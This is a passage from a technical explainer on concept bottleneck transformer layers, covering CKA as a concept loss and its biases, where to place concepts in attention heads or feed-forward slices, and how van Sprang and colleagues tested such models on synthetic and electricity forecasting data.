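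p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

The predictor receives these mixtures for all the concepts, joined end to end. With 112 attributes and 16 numbers per vector, its input has 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The concept loss applies only to p.

This can recover accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Two bird species with identical attributes may both have a probability of 1 for "black wings", but the network computes v⁺ from the photograph, so v⁺ can differ between them. Zarlenga and colleagues report task accuracy comparable to, or better than, that of ordinary networks trained without concepts.

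The model is more accurate but harder to interpret. A user who reads "black wings: 0.95" sees only p, while the predictor also uses whatever else the vector contains. The user can still correct a mistake by setting p to 0 or 1, which replaces the mixture with one of the two vectors, but the concept loss doesn't control what those vectors represent.

### Matching a whole vector with CKA

A CBTL also has a vector for each concept, but its concept loss applies to the whole vector. CKA is a stricter constraint than training a linear map from the head's output to the concept and penalizing the map's errors, because unrelated content in the output lowers the CKA score. The linear map's loss would be zero whenever some weighted sum of the numbers in the output equaled the concept, regardless of what else the output contained.

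Let X be a table of the component's outputs, with one row per example and one column per number in the component. Let Y be a table of the concept's values for the same examples. To compute linear CKA, one first subtracts each column's mean, so that every column averages zero. Then one computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of examples i and j, which measures how similarly the component represents them, and L does the same for the concept. Finally, one compares the two tables entry by entry:

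CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√ΣKᵢⱼ² · √ΣLᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two forms give the same number. K and L have the same size even if X and Y have different widths, which is why CKA can compare a 64-number head with a one-number concept. If both have only one column, CKA is the square of their ordinary correlation.

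Van Sprang and colleagues print the second form without the centring step, which *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes as standard practice. Centring makes a large difference. For example, a concept with the values (11, 11, 9, 9) over four time steps and a component with the values (11, 9, 11, 9) are uncorrelated, so their CKA is 0, but without centring the formula gives 0.98 because both are always close to 10. Implementations of the loss should therefore subtract the means first. If a concept has the same value throughout a batch, centring leaves only zeros and CKA is undefined, so that concept has to be left out of the loss for the batch.

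The CBTL's total loss is

(1 − α) · task loss + α · (1 − mean CKA),

where the mean is over the components that have a concept. The free component doesn't count. The setting α plays the same part as λ does in joint training. Dividing the formula by 1 − α shows that α = 0.3, which van Sprang and colleagues use for real data, gives the CKA term a weight of about 0.43 relative to the task loss. The value of 0.8 that they use for a synthetic series gives it a weight of 4. At α = 0 the concepts have no influence, and at α = 1 nothing trains the model to forecast. Between these extremes the cost in accuracy can be small, as van Sprang and colleagues found in their early experiments on electricity data.

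The same α can give the concepts different amounts of influence on different datasets. The CKA term is never more than α, while the forecasting error has no upper limit. With α = 0.3, an error of about 0.2, as on the electricity data, adds 0.14 to the total loss, and an error of about 3.6, as on the influenza data, adds 2.5. The concepts probably had less influence on training with the influenza data, although this also depends on how quickly each loss changes. Averaging the scores can also hide a poorly matched concept, because scores of 0.99 and 0.61 give the same loss as two scores of 0.80.

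### An example with four time steps

Suppose the concept is "daytime", with the value 1 for two daytime steps and −1 for two night steps, which gives the column (1, 1, −1, −1). This column already averages zero. In its table L, the entry for a pair of steps is 1 if both are daytime or both are night, and −1 otherwise.

A head that outputs the same numbers has the same table, so it scores 1. A head that outputs (2, 2, −2, −2) has a table with every entry four times as large, but the denominator cancels this factor and the score is still 1. A head that outputs (−1, −1, 1, 1) also scores 1, because flipping the signs of both factors leaves each product unchanged. A squared-error loss would penalize the doubled head by 1 per time step and the flipped head by 4.

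Now give the head a second column, (a, −a, a, −a), which is uncorrelated with daytime. The matrix XᵀX then has 4 and 4a² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the score is

16 / (4√(1 + a⁴) · 4) = 1/√(1 + a⁴).

When a = 1, the unrelated signal is as strong as the concept and the score falls to 0.71. When a = 0.5, the score is 0.97, although the unrelated signal has a quarter of the concept's variance. A score of 0.99 allows an unrelated signal with about 14% of the concept's variance. (That figure is arithmetic from the formula, not a measurement of a trained model. Van Sprang and colleagues report a score of 0.99 for their hour-of-day component on the electricity data, which leaves room for such a signal but doesn't show that there is one.)

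The layer can hold more unrelated content at the same score if that content is spread over more columns. With m extra columns, all uncorrelated with the concept and with each other, the score is 1/√(1 + ma⁴), while their total variance is ma² times the concept's. In a 64-number head, as in the original transformer, one column could match the concept and the other 63 could hold unrelated signals. At a score of 0.99, those signals could together have 113% of the concept's variance. The next layer can still use a low-variance signal by multiplying it by a large weight.

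The concept loss discourages large amounts of unrelated information but does little about small amounts that help the forecast. At a = 0.1, the second column lowers CKA by 0.00005, while a squared-error loss with a target of zero for that column would add a penalty of 0.01. In a CBTL with two concepts and α = 0.3, the column increases the total loss by 0.0000075, so keeping it lowers the total loss if it reduces the forecasting error by more than about 0.00001. At a = 0.5, it would have to reduce the error by about 0.006, or 3% of the electricity model's error of roughly 0.2.

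CKA also doesn't determine the direction in which the head represents its concept. Multiplying a head's output by any rotation matrix leaves K unchanged, so "daytime" may be in the first column, in the last, or spread over all of them. This doesn't harm the forecast, because the next layer learns to use whatever arrangement training produces, but it makes the concept harder to change by hand. A radiologist can set the bone-spur unit in the x-ray model to 2, but nobody knows in advance which 64 numbers represent "3 p.m." in a CBTL. The experimenter has to copy the head's output from a run in which it was 3 p.m.

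### Whether CKA's known weaknesses matter in training

Researchers have mostly used CKA to compare finished networks, and most criticism of it concerns that use. Davari and colleagues show that moving some of the examples can change the score drastically. They generated two clouds of 10,000 points each and shifted one as a block. Each cloud kept its internal arrangement, but the CKA between the original and shifted versions soon fell below 0.2. In an image network, they shifted part of the data in a direction that left a linear classifier's accuracy above 90%, and CKA dropped to nearly zero. Moving even one point out of tens of thousands could lower the score a great deal if they moved it far enough.

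For a concept layer, this kind of error mostly makes the loss too strict. A component that tracks the hour perfectly except at one extreme reading gets a low score, and further training goes toward correcting that reading. This may waste effort, but it doesn't mislabel the component.

A false high score is more worrying, and Davari and colleagues also show that training can produce one. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further with a loss that kept its outputs the same while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen values. They could make all the layers score as highly similar, with 85.5% accuracy, or as dissimilar, with 85.4%. They also produced patterns of scores in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot. In its last hidden layer, a network trained for high similarity had moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, although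 the loss didn't specify this solution.

In that experiment, both layers in each comparison belonged to the network, so training could change both. In a CBTL, the concept's values are fixed, and a component can't get a high score by giving a few examples extreme values if the concept has none. This wouldn't work for the hour of day, for example, because it has no outliers.

However, an autoregressive forecast might have outliers, which can inflate the score. If a concept varies by about 1 at 99 time steps and jumps to 30 at the hundredth, a component that matches the jump but is unrelated to the concept everywhere else has a correlation of about 0.9 with it, and a CKA of 0.81. This example is extreme, but demand and traffic series do have peaks. A builder can check for the problem by recomputing the score without the largest values.

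Concepts with several columns have a related weakness. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA close to zero, because the score depends on how strongly each network scales or duplicates its features. In training, columns with high variance therefore dominate the target. If a concept consists of two unrelated signals, one three times as large as the other, a component that matches only the larger signal scores 0.994. Standardizing the concept's columns before training avoids this, since the same component would then score 0.71.

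### Small batches

CKA compares examples with one another, so it needs a batch, and in small batches it is biased upwards. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, studied this because brain recordings often have far more measurements than examples. For unrelated random data with N examples and widths P₁ and P₂, they give the approximation

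CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂)).

The table applies it to a component with 64 numbers and a concept with 1 column (like the hour of day), 64 columns, or 321 columns (the number of customers in the electricity data). All the scores should be near zero because there is nothing to match.

| Columns in the concept | 32 examples | 3,072 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
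| 64 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 321 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

Van Sprang and colleagues train on batches of 32. If every time step counts as an example, 32 series of 96 steps give 3,072 rows and the bias is small. If each series counts as one example, there are only 32 rows. The actual case falls between the table's two columns, because neighbouring time steps are similar and so provide less information than independent ones. Columns in real data are also correlated, so 321 customers with similar daily habits behave like a much smaller number of independent signals.

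The hour of day is a one-column concept, so with 32 examples the formula gives a bias of at most 0.17, however wide the component is. This bias cannot explain a score of 0.99. It could explain much of a high score for a wide concept, and during training it would also slightly raise the score of a component that spreads its variance over many columns.

The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, where each example is compared with itself. These entries are always positive, and in wide data they are large compared with the others, so two unrelated tables look alike. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and ranges from −1 to 1. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns, standard CKA rose towards 1 while the debiased version stayed near zero. They also note that earlier researchers who used CKA as a training loss to make image networks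 resemble brain activity did not say whether they used the debiased version.

Their other precaution is to shuffle the examples in one of the two tables and recompute the score. With one kind of brain recording, standard CKA was as high after shuffling as before, so the original score didn't depend on which image the person was looking at. The same test works for a CBTL. If shuffling the hours leaves the hour component's score high, the score isn't evidence that the component represents the hour.

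### Losses that leave less freedom

Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, examine CKA as a loss for training a small network to imitate the hidden layers of a large one. They prove that this loss can be close to zero while the dot products between examples still differ considerably. Their proof shrinks all the points and shifts them together in a new direction. This change wouldn't matter much in a concept layer, because a constant shift carries no information about the hour and the centring step would remove it anyway. But they also illustrate the theorem with a case in which only some of the points move in new directions, which is the same problem as the second column in the four-step example.

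They propose Procrustes distance instead. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points closest to the other, then measures the remaining distance. In the four-step example, the squared distance per time step is a² for the head with the unrelated column, so at a = 0.1 it is 0.01, compared with 0.00005 for CKA. The doubled head gets a penalty of 1, and the flipped head still gets none. In tests with the language models BERT and OPT, their geometry-based losses improved the small networks' performance by up to two percentage points. These tests provide evidence about imitation rather than concepts, but the calculation suggests that Procrustes distance would keep small unrelated signals out of a component more effectively. It would also leave less room for the useful extra detail that van Sprang and colleagues wanted to preserve.

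Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced for image networks in 2020, fixes the direction as well. It first whitens a layer's activations, which gives every unit a mean of zero and a variance of one and removes correlations between units. It then rotates the result so that example images of each concept get high values on one chosen unit. These two steps settle the direction, sign and scale that CKA leaves open. The examples can come from a separate dataset, so the training images don't need concept labels.

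Requiring units to be uncorrelated limits how closely they can match concepts that are themselves correlated, as the hour of day and the autoregressive forecast could be. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 and their units share the mismatch equally, neither unit's correlation with its concept can exceed 0.97. For concepts with a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 0.89. CKA does not impose this limit, because the loss compares each component only with its own concept.

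## Assigning concepts to attention heads and feed-forward slices

A concept loss compares a component with its concept, so the builder must first decide which of a transformer's numbers make up the component. This was easy in the x-ray model because each finding got one unit. For the CBTL, van Sprang and colleagues had to choose a layer, a block within it, and a way to divide the block's output. They worked mainly with Autoformer, a forecasting transformer that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its encoder processes the past readings, and its decoder produces the forecast from the encoder's output and some inputs of its own.

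### The layer and the block

Van Sprang and colleagues use a three-layer encoder and make the second layer the bottleneck. They chose the encoder because in Autoformer it concentrates on seasonal patterns, while the decoder builds up the long-term trend. The encoder's focus suits a concept like the hour of day. Putting the bottleneck in the middle also leaves one layer before it to prepare the components' inputs and one after it to combine their outputs.

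An ordinary encoder layer turns its input X into an output X′ in two steps:

S = LayerNorm(Att(X) + X)

X′ = LayerNorm(FF(S) + S).

Att is the attention block, FF is the feed-forward block, and LayerNorm rescales each time step's vector. The terms "+ X" and "+ S" are the residual connections. (Autoformer has a step that filters out the slow trend where these formulas have LayerNorm, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

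The builder puts the concepts in one of the two blocks and deletes the residual connection around that block. The first line becomes S = LayerNorm(Att(X)) if the concepts go in the attention block, and the second line becomes X′ = LayerNorm(FF(S)) if they go in the feed-forward block. The other block keeps its residual connection, which doesn't let information bypass the concepts. In the attention version, the remaining "+ S" carries only information that has already passed through the heads. In the feed-forward version, the remaining "+ X" comes before the bottleneck, so the information it carries must still pass through FF.

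### A toy layer of width 12

Suppose each time step's vector has 12 numbers and the layer has three components of four numbers each. The layout is then as follows.

| Component | Concept | Attention version | Feed-forward version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Autoregressive forecast | Output of head 1 | Numbers 1–4 of the block's output |
| 2 | Hour of day | Output of head 2 | Numbers 5–8 |
| 3 | None (free) | Output of head 3 | Numbers 9–12 |

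Any concept can be assigned to any head, because the heads start out interchangeable. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged.

In the attention version, the concept loss applies to the heads' outputs before the output projection, the last point at which each head has its own four numbers. The projection multiplies the 12 joined numbers by a 12 × 12 matrix, so each output number is a weighted sum of all 12. The fifth number might be 0.6 times a number from the forecast head, plus 0.5 times one from the hour head, minus 0.2 times one from the free head. The hour head's contribution is still a separate term in the sum, W₂r₂, so replacing its output r₂ with r₂′ changes all 12 numbers by W₂(r₂′ − r₂).

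In the feed-forward version, the loss applies to the block's final output. Since no projection follows, replacing the hour slice changes only numbers 5 to 8. However, the block computes all three slices from the same intermediate numbers, so when training adjusts the block's first matrix to improve the hour slice, it also changes the inputs to the forecast slice. Attention heads don't interfere in this way, because each has its own weights, but the projection that follows them mixes their outputs.

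Neither kind of separation lasts past the third layer, which mixes everything. Even before that, LayerNorm divides all 12 numbers by a shared standard deviation, so a large change to the hour slice slightly rescales the others.

The two blocks also differ in which time steps they can use. An autoregressive forecast is a weighted sum of readings from many time steps. An attention head can gather these readings itself, but a feed-forward block works on one time step at a time, so its slice can represent the forecast only if earlier attention blocks have already gathered the necessary readings into the current step's vector.

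An Autoformer head compares the series with delayed copies of itself and combines the copies at the delays that match best, rather than weighting individual positions. In hourly data, a copy delayed by 24 steps has the same hour of day at every position, so a head can combine copies delayed by whole days without mixing different hours. A delay of five steps would mix 3 p.m. with 10 a.m. The component is the head's output after it combines the copies.

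### How many components, and how wide

Van Sprang and colleagues note that a number of heads that is a multiple of the number of concepts is convenient, because each concept then gets the same number of heads. The original Autoformer has eight heads per layer, which don't divide evenly among three components, while the CBTL models use three heads. A layer with six heads could give two to each component. With feed-forward slices, the number of components doesn't depend on the number of heads, but the width may not divide evenly. For three components, a width of 512, as in the original transformer, gives two slices of 171 numbers and one of 170.

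Width limits how well a component can match its concept, because a component with w numbers can't reproduce more than w unrelated signals. One number per time step is enough for the hour of day, but a forecast for many customers has a column for each customer. If a concept has n unrelated columns of equal variance, with n larger than w, the highest possible CKA is √(w/n). The toy layer has three components of four numbers each, so a component could score at most 0.67 for a concept with nine such columns. With two components of six numbers, the limit would be 0.82. Adding a component to a layer of fixed width can therefore lower the scores of the others by making them narrower.

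This calculation overstates the problem for the electricity data because the 321 customers have similar habits, so a much narrower component can reproduce most of the variation.

### Which way the slices run

The toy layout cuts each time step's vector into three, but the notation in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* could also mean that the slices divide the series into periods. The paper defines the components as "slices (in d1)" of the feed-forward output Z, a d₁ × d₂ table, which stack up to the original table. The model's input is a table with one row per time step, and if Z follows the same pattern, d₁ counts time steps. For an input of 96 steps, component 1 would then be the full vectors for steps 1 to 32, component 2 those for steps 33 to 64, and component 3 the rest, so the model would have an hour component only for the middle third of the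 series.

It is unclear from the paper's formulas whether the table's rows or its columns are time steps. The feed-forward block multiplies by its weights on the right, as in xW₁, which fits rows. The attention block multiplies the joined heads by its output matrix on the left, which fits columns. If the columns are time steps, d₁ is the width of the vector.

Other evidence suggests that the slices divide the width rather than the time steps. Van Sprang and colleagues say that each time step should map to each concept so that they can calculate CKA. If each slice covered a different period, step 10 would have a forecast component but no hour component. A diagram of the feed-forward version also follows a single token, which has no time axis to divide, through the block and splits the output of the last linear layer into three parts. Replacing the hour slice almost completely repaired forecasts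 made with wrong timestamps, which would be surprising if the slice covered only a third of the steps.

Anyone who rebuilds the layer should check which axis the code slices, because a mistake would be easy to miss. Programs usually store these values in an array with axes for batch, time and width. The time axis has length 96, which is divisible by three, so slicing along it would run without an error, and CKA would still return a score for each slice.

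Requiring a value for every concept at every time step also complicates the autoregressive forecast. Van Sprang and colleagues give the autoregressive model as many weights as the input has steps, but only the last step has that much history within the input. The builder therefore needs a way to compute values for the earlier steps, such as using readings from before the input begins.

### What removing the residual connection achieves

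If the residual connection stayed in place, the three heads could match their concepts perfectly and still contribute nothing to the forecast. The concept loss applies before the output projection, so training could shrink the projection's weights to zero without lowering any CKA score. The model would then forecast from X alone.

An intact residual connection would also make interventions harder to interpret. Suppose it is 9 a.m. and an experimenter replaces the hour component with one from 3 p.m. The next block would receive X + Att(X), in which the heads represent 3 p.m. and X still represents 9 a.m. If the forecast barely changed, she couldn't tell whether the model ignores the hour or reads it from X.

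Without the connection, the output projection can't shrink to zero, because nothing would get through. But training can still shrink W₂, the hour head's part of the projection, if the other heads carry enough information for the forecast. In the feed-forward version, the third layer can ignore numbers 5 to 8 in the same way. A high CKA score therefore shows that a component resembles its concept, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

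Removing the residual connection may reduce accuracy, as van Sprang and colleagues acknowledge. Residual connections make deep networks easier to train, and they preserve details that a block would otherwise have to copy. The encoder has six of them, two in each layer, and the CBTL removes only one.

Information can also reach the forecast without going through the encoder. Besides the future timestamps, Autoformer's decoder receives the more recent half of the past readings, split into a trend and a seasonal part. A forecast could therefore follow yesterday's demand closely even if every component in the encoder carried no information. Van Sprang and colleagues say that all information passes through the bottleneck, which is true of the encoder but not of the whole model.

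### What the free component adds

If the encoder had only two components, both tied to concepts, any other information it learned about a dataset, such as a second, smaller peak in daily electricity use that the linear forecast misses, could only get through as leakage in those components. The free component can carry this information separately, and training shapes it only through the forecasting error.

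In the toy layer, the free component adds four unconstrained numbers per time step. An intact residual connection would add 12, already mixed into the vector that the next block receives. The free component is easier to study because its location is known. An experimenter can set it to zero to see how the forecast changes, or set the other two components to zero to see what the decoder produces from the free component alone.

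But nothing keeps the named concepts out of the free component. The ninth number could encode the hour of day as accurately as the hour slice does, with no penalty. The third layer could then get the hour from the ninth number, and numbers 5 to 8 would have no influence even if they matched the hour perfectly. Leaving out the free component avoids this particular problem. Van Sprang and colleagues found similar forecasting errors with and without it on most of their six real datasets.

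### Attention over a list of concepts

*Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Concept Transformer, a module at the end of a classifier. Its heads attend to concepts, whereas in a CBTL a concept belongs to a head. The head compares the input's features with a learned vector for each concept on a user-defined list, which gives a weight for each concept rather than for each position in the input.

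Each concept also has a value vector, which determines how it affects the classes. If a_c is the weight on concept c, and v_c(y) is the entry for class y in that concept's value vector, then the score for the class is

score(y) = Σ a_c v_c(y),

summed over the concepts. The log-probability of a class is its score minus a constant that is the same for all classes. Suppose the weights for a photograph are 0.6 on "hooked bill", 0.3 on "black wings" and 0.1 on "white belly", and the entries for one species are 2, −1 and 0.5. The score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the hooked bill accounts for 1.2 of it.

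Rigotti and colleagues call such explanations faithful by design, because each concept's exact contribution can be calculated from this linear relation. They also train the attention weights to agree with known relations between inputs, concepts and classes, to make the explanations plausible to a user. This training has the same role as the concept loss in a CBM. Without it, the sum would still be exact, but the weight labelled "hooked bill" could depend on any feature of the input.

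This is a stricter bottleneck than a CBTL. The value vectors are the same for every photograph, so only the weights carry information from the image to the output. A CBTL sends a whole vector for each concept, and nobody can follow what the third layer and the decoder do with it by adding up a few terms. The exactness covers only the last step, though, because the network that computes the weights is as opaque as any other. A weight's exact value can also leak information, just as a bone-spur score can.

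Attention weights are also harder to interpret than the units of a CBM. Ordinary attention weights add up to one, so each weight is a share of attention and can't be read as the probability that a concept is present. If a bird has a hooked bill and black wings, the two concepts can't both have a weight of 1, and if ten listed attributes are all present, their average weight is at most 0.1. A list of concepts also suits those that are present or absent better than those with a numerical value. The hour of day would need 24 entries, and it isn't obvious how to include an autoregressive forecast.

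### Attention maps for parts of a bird

A concept like "hooked bill" corresponds to a region of the photograph as well as a part of the network, so part-factorized attention gives each body part its own attention map, a set of weights over the patches of the image. The model computes every attribute of the bill from the patches that the bill's map selects, and every attribute of the wings from those that the wing map selects. A user can check the map as well as the attribute, and can spot an error if the model predicts a hooked bill while the bill's map covers a branch.

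The CUB dataset has the annotations needed for such a check. People have marked 15 body parts in the photographs and recorded whether each is visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses these annotations to evaluate spatial faithfulness, which is whether a model's evidence for a concept comes from the right part of the image.

The usual majority-vote targets for CUB make it harder to tie bill attributes to the bill's patches, because the target may be "hooked" even when the bill is out of the frame. The model can't learn that label from the bill, so training pushes it to use some other clue to the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* notes that CUB also has separate labels for each image, covering 312 attributes, which the builder could use instead.

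Even a correct map doesn't prove that the evidence came from the bill. If the network's earlier layers have exchanged information between patches, the vector at the bill's position may also describe the wings and the background. This is the spatial version of the problem with the free component, since the vector can hold more than information about the location it is named for. Covering the rest of the bird and rerunning the model would be a better test than looking at the map.

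### Controlling which examples train which weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, assigns a concept to a part of the network during training without comparing any component with a target. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error, so a single example can update the whole network. In gradient routing, the builder multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. The example can't change weights where the mask is zero.

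In the toy layer, a builder might want the third slice to handle public holidays. She would set the mask so that errors on holidays update only the weights that produce numbers 9 to 12, while errors on other days update the layer as usual. She needs to know which days are holidays, but she doesn't have to choose a vector to represent them. To check whether it worked, she could set numbers 9 to 12 to zero and see whether forecasts get worse on holidays and stay the same on other days.

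This gives a weaker guarantee about meaning than a concept loss. The slice contains whatever helped with the forecasts for holidays, which might include cold weather if most holidays fall in winter. The mask also applies only to the updates, so all 12 numbers are available every day when the model runs, and the other slices can learn something useful for holidays from similar days, such as Sundays.

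Gradient routing is best suited to topics or skills that only some examples involve. It would work poorly for the hour of day, because every time step has an hour, so there is no natural set of examples to confine to one slice. A CKA loss, by contrast, needs a concept that varies, because it can't produce a score for a constant one. The two methods could be combined, using a concept loss to shape the hour component and gradient routing to keep a particular kind of example out of it.

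### Finding the heads after training

All of these methods change how the model trains. For a large language model that someone else has trained, it may be more practical to look for attention heads related to a concept. Su, Kempe and Ullrich, in *From Concepts to Components*, argue that research of this kind has mostly studied feed-forward neurons and simple facts, such as Paris being in France. Their method, SAMD (scalable attention module discovery), looks for attention heads instead and is meant to work for concepts of any complexity.

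SAMD represents a concept as a vector, computes the cosine similarity between that vector and each head's output, and selects the K heads with the highest similarity. The selected heads can be in different layers. An experimenter can then multiply these heads' outputs by a number above 1 to strengthen the concept, or below 1 to weaken it, and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

The user can add a concept at any time without retraining. But the search always returns K heads, even if the model has no clear representation of the concept or spreads it over many more heads than K. The selected heads may also have other functions, so weakening them can affect more than the concept.

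The two approaches can also be used together. A CBTL with three layers of three heads has nine heads, and only one of them is supposed to represent the hour. Some heads in the first layer may also match the hour, since the bottleneck's input must contain information about it. A search of the third layer would show which heads still represent the hour after the bottleneck. An experimenter could then replace the hour component and check whether those heads change.

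## Testing a transformer layer built this way

To check their CBTL models, van Sprang and colleagues measured how similar each component is to its concept, decoded components one at a time to see the forecast each gives, replaced the hour component in the middle of a run, and compared forecasting errors with and without the bottleneck. A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

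### Similarity on an artificial series

They began with an artificial series, because they could then know exactly what it consists of. It is the sum of three functions:

f₁(t) = sin(2πt)

f₂(t) = ½ sin(4πt + π/4)

f₃(t) = ¼ sin(6πt + π/2) + ε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They trained an Autoformer with a bottleneck in the attention block and gave each of its three heads one of these functions as a concept. This left no free component. The table gives the CKA scores, along with those of the heads in the neighbouring layers, which had no assigned concepts. The last row is a calculation of what an unprocessed copy of the series would score.

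| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head for f₁ | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Head for f₂ | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Head for f₃ | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Heads in the layer before | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Heads in the layer after | 0.04 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.01 |
| Copy of the series | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The score of 0.37 looks like a failure, but f₃ is mostly noise. Its sine wave has a variance of 1/32, or 0.031, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. A head that reproduced the sine wave perfectly and none of the noise would score 0.031/0.071, or about 0.44. So the head has probably learned most of the regular part. (In principle it could score above 0.44. The noise is in the input, so a head could recover it by subtracting the other two sine waves from the series. But an Autoformer head combines delayed copies of the series, which tends to average noise out.)

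The 0.93 for f₁ is weaker evidence that the training worked than the 0.97 for f₂. The f₁ wave makes up 72% of the series' variance, so even a copy of the series scores 0.72, and the heads in the previous layer score 0.78 without any concept loss. For f₂, the heads in the previous layer score only 0.16.

In the layer after the bottleneck, the heads score only 0.04 for f₁, although f₁ is the largest part of what the model has to forecast. f₁ may still reach the decoder through the third layer's residual connection or through the recent readings that the decoder receives directly. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these routes.

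The model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over five training runs with different random seeds. Van Sprang and colleagues describe this as forecasting well, which seems generous. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.70, or 1 if they rescaled the series to unit variance first. A perfect forecast of the three waves would still have an error of about 0.04 to 0.06 from the noise.

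These results are for α = 0.8, where α is the weight on the concept loss. Lower values gave slightly worse forecasts, so the concepts seem to have helped here. This is about the most favourable case possible, since the three concepts add up exactly to the series.

### Similarity on electricity data

The electricity dataset contains the hourly consumption of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014. Here the concepts were the autoregressive forecast and the hour of day, α was 0.3, and the third component was free. Van Sprang and colleagues computed the scores below for the feed-forward version on three batches of 32 test series.

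| | Autoregressive forecast | Hour of day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast component | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Hour component | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Free component | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| First layer | 0.36–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Third layer | 0.35–0.46 | 0.53–0.86 |
| Autoformer without a bottleneck, all layers | 0.12–0.39 | 0.03–0.35 |

Both named components match their concepts far better than any component of the ordinary Autoformer. This is good evidence that the concept loss worked, since both models were trained on the same data.

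But the free component scores 0.45 for similarity to the hour of day, higher than any part of the ordinary model. Some similarity is unavoidable in a series with a daily cycle. Even so, information about the hour is not confined to the hour-of-day component.

The scores of up to 0.86 in the third layer are less of a problem. If the model uses the hour component, the next layer has to read it, so that layer will probably contain the hour too. Van Sprang and colleagues point out that the other layers also learned the concepts, and argue that this doesn't affect the interpretability of the bottleneck. Their argument is reasonable for the third layer, but it doesn't cover the free component, which is inside the bottleneck.

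The table also shows something about the forecast component's errors. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables of similarities, so the angles obey the triangle inequality. The hour component is about 8° from the hour (a score of 0.99) and 70° from the autoregressive forecast (0.34). The two concepts must therefore be between 62° and 78° apart, which corresponds to a CKA between 0.20 and 0.47. The forecast component scores only 0.12 for the hour, so it resembles the hour less than the autoregressive forecast itself does. Part of what it fails to reproduce is probably the daily rhythm, which the hour component already supplies. (This is approximate, since the published scores are averages.)

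The scores for other time features fell almost to zero. Day of year scored between 0.10 and 0.27 in the ordinary Autoformer, but at most 0.03 in every layer of the CBTL model. The model may have lost the information about the season, or it may still represent the season with much lower variance than the hour. CKA can't distinguish these cases, but a linear probe for day of year could.

The scores also changed between publications without explanation. In their 2024 preprint, van Sprang and colleagues reported that the feed-forward version scored 0.61 for the autoregressive forecast and 0.77 for the hour, instead of 0.80 and 0.99. Both publications use α = 0.3 and report the same forecasting errors to three decimal places. The researchers may have measured a different set of trained models or calculated CKA differently. Until someone reproduces the scores, the differences of about 0.2 are a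 better estimate of their uncertainty than the published standard deviations, which are 0.02 or less.

The preprint also reports that raising α above 0.5 did not raise the bottleneck's scores further, though some components in other layers kept becoming more similar to the concepts. A builder who wants a closer match will need a different loss or different concepts.

### Decoding one component at a time

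To see what a component would contribute to a forecast, which a similarity score doesn't show, van Sprang and colleagues used Decoder Lens, a method that Langedijk and colleagues introduced in 2023. It feeds an intermediate layer's output into the model's decoder, skipping the layers in between. The decoder turns that output into a forecast, which one can plot beside the true series.

The researchers first decoded the whole bottleneck. They then decoded each of the three components separately by setting the other two to zero, which they say is close to the components' mean. On an electricity series, the forecast component gave a smooth curve with the right period, similar to the linear model's forecast. The hour component gave a curve with a daily period. The free component gave faster variations, including a low second peak in daily use.

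They also zeroed the two named components and let the third layer run as usual before decoding. The forecast again had many fast variations. This version is closer to normal use because the decoder was trained on the third layer's output. When the decoder receives the second layer's output instead, an odd curve may come from that mismatch rather than from the component.

The plots are most informative about the free component, because nobody specified what it should contain. A similarity score measures how closely a component matches a given concept, so it can only test guesses. Decoding can suggest a guess, such as "this component handles the evening peak", which one could then test on other series.

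The plots are weaker evidence about the named components, because the decoder has its own inputs and might produce a daily rhythm even if all three components were zero. A plot of that case would be the natural comparison. If it showed the same rhythm, the hour component's curve would be little evidence about the component itself.

The plots also come from a single example, and the comparison is by eye. One could measure the resemblance by decoding the forecast component for many series and correlating each curve with the linear model's forecast, then doing the same for the free component. Much higher correlations for the forecast component would show that the resemblance is specific to the component trained for it.

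### Replacing the hour component

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a component, by replacing its output with the output from another run. Van Sprang and colleagues applied it to the hour of day on the electricity data:

1. They ran the model with the correct timestamps and kept the output of the hour component.
2. They delayed the input timestamps by a fixed number of hours, ran the model again and measured the forecasting error.
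3. They repeated the run with delayed timestamps, but put in the hour component's output from the first run.

They did this for delays of up to 23 hours. Let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be the forecast, hour and free slices from the correct run, and Z̃₁, Z̃₂ and Z̃₃ the same slices from the delayed run. The patch changes the third layer's input from (Z̃₁, Z̃₂, Z̃₃) to (Z̃₁, Z₂, Z̃₃).

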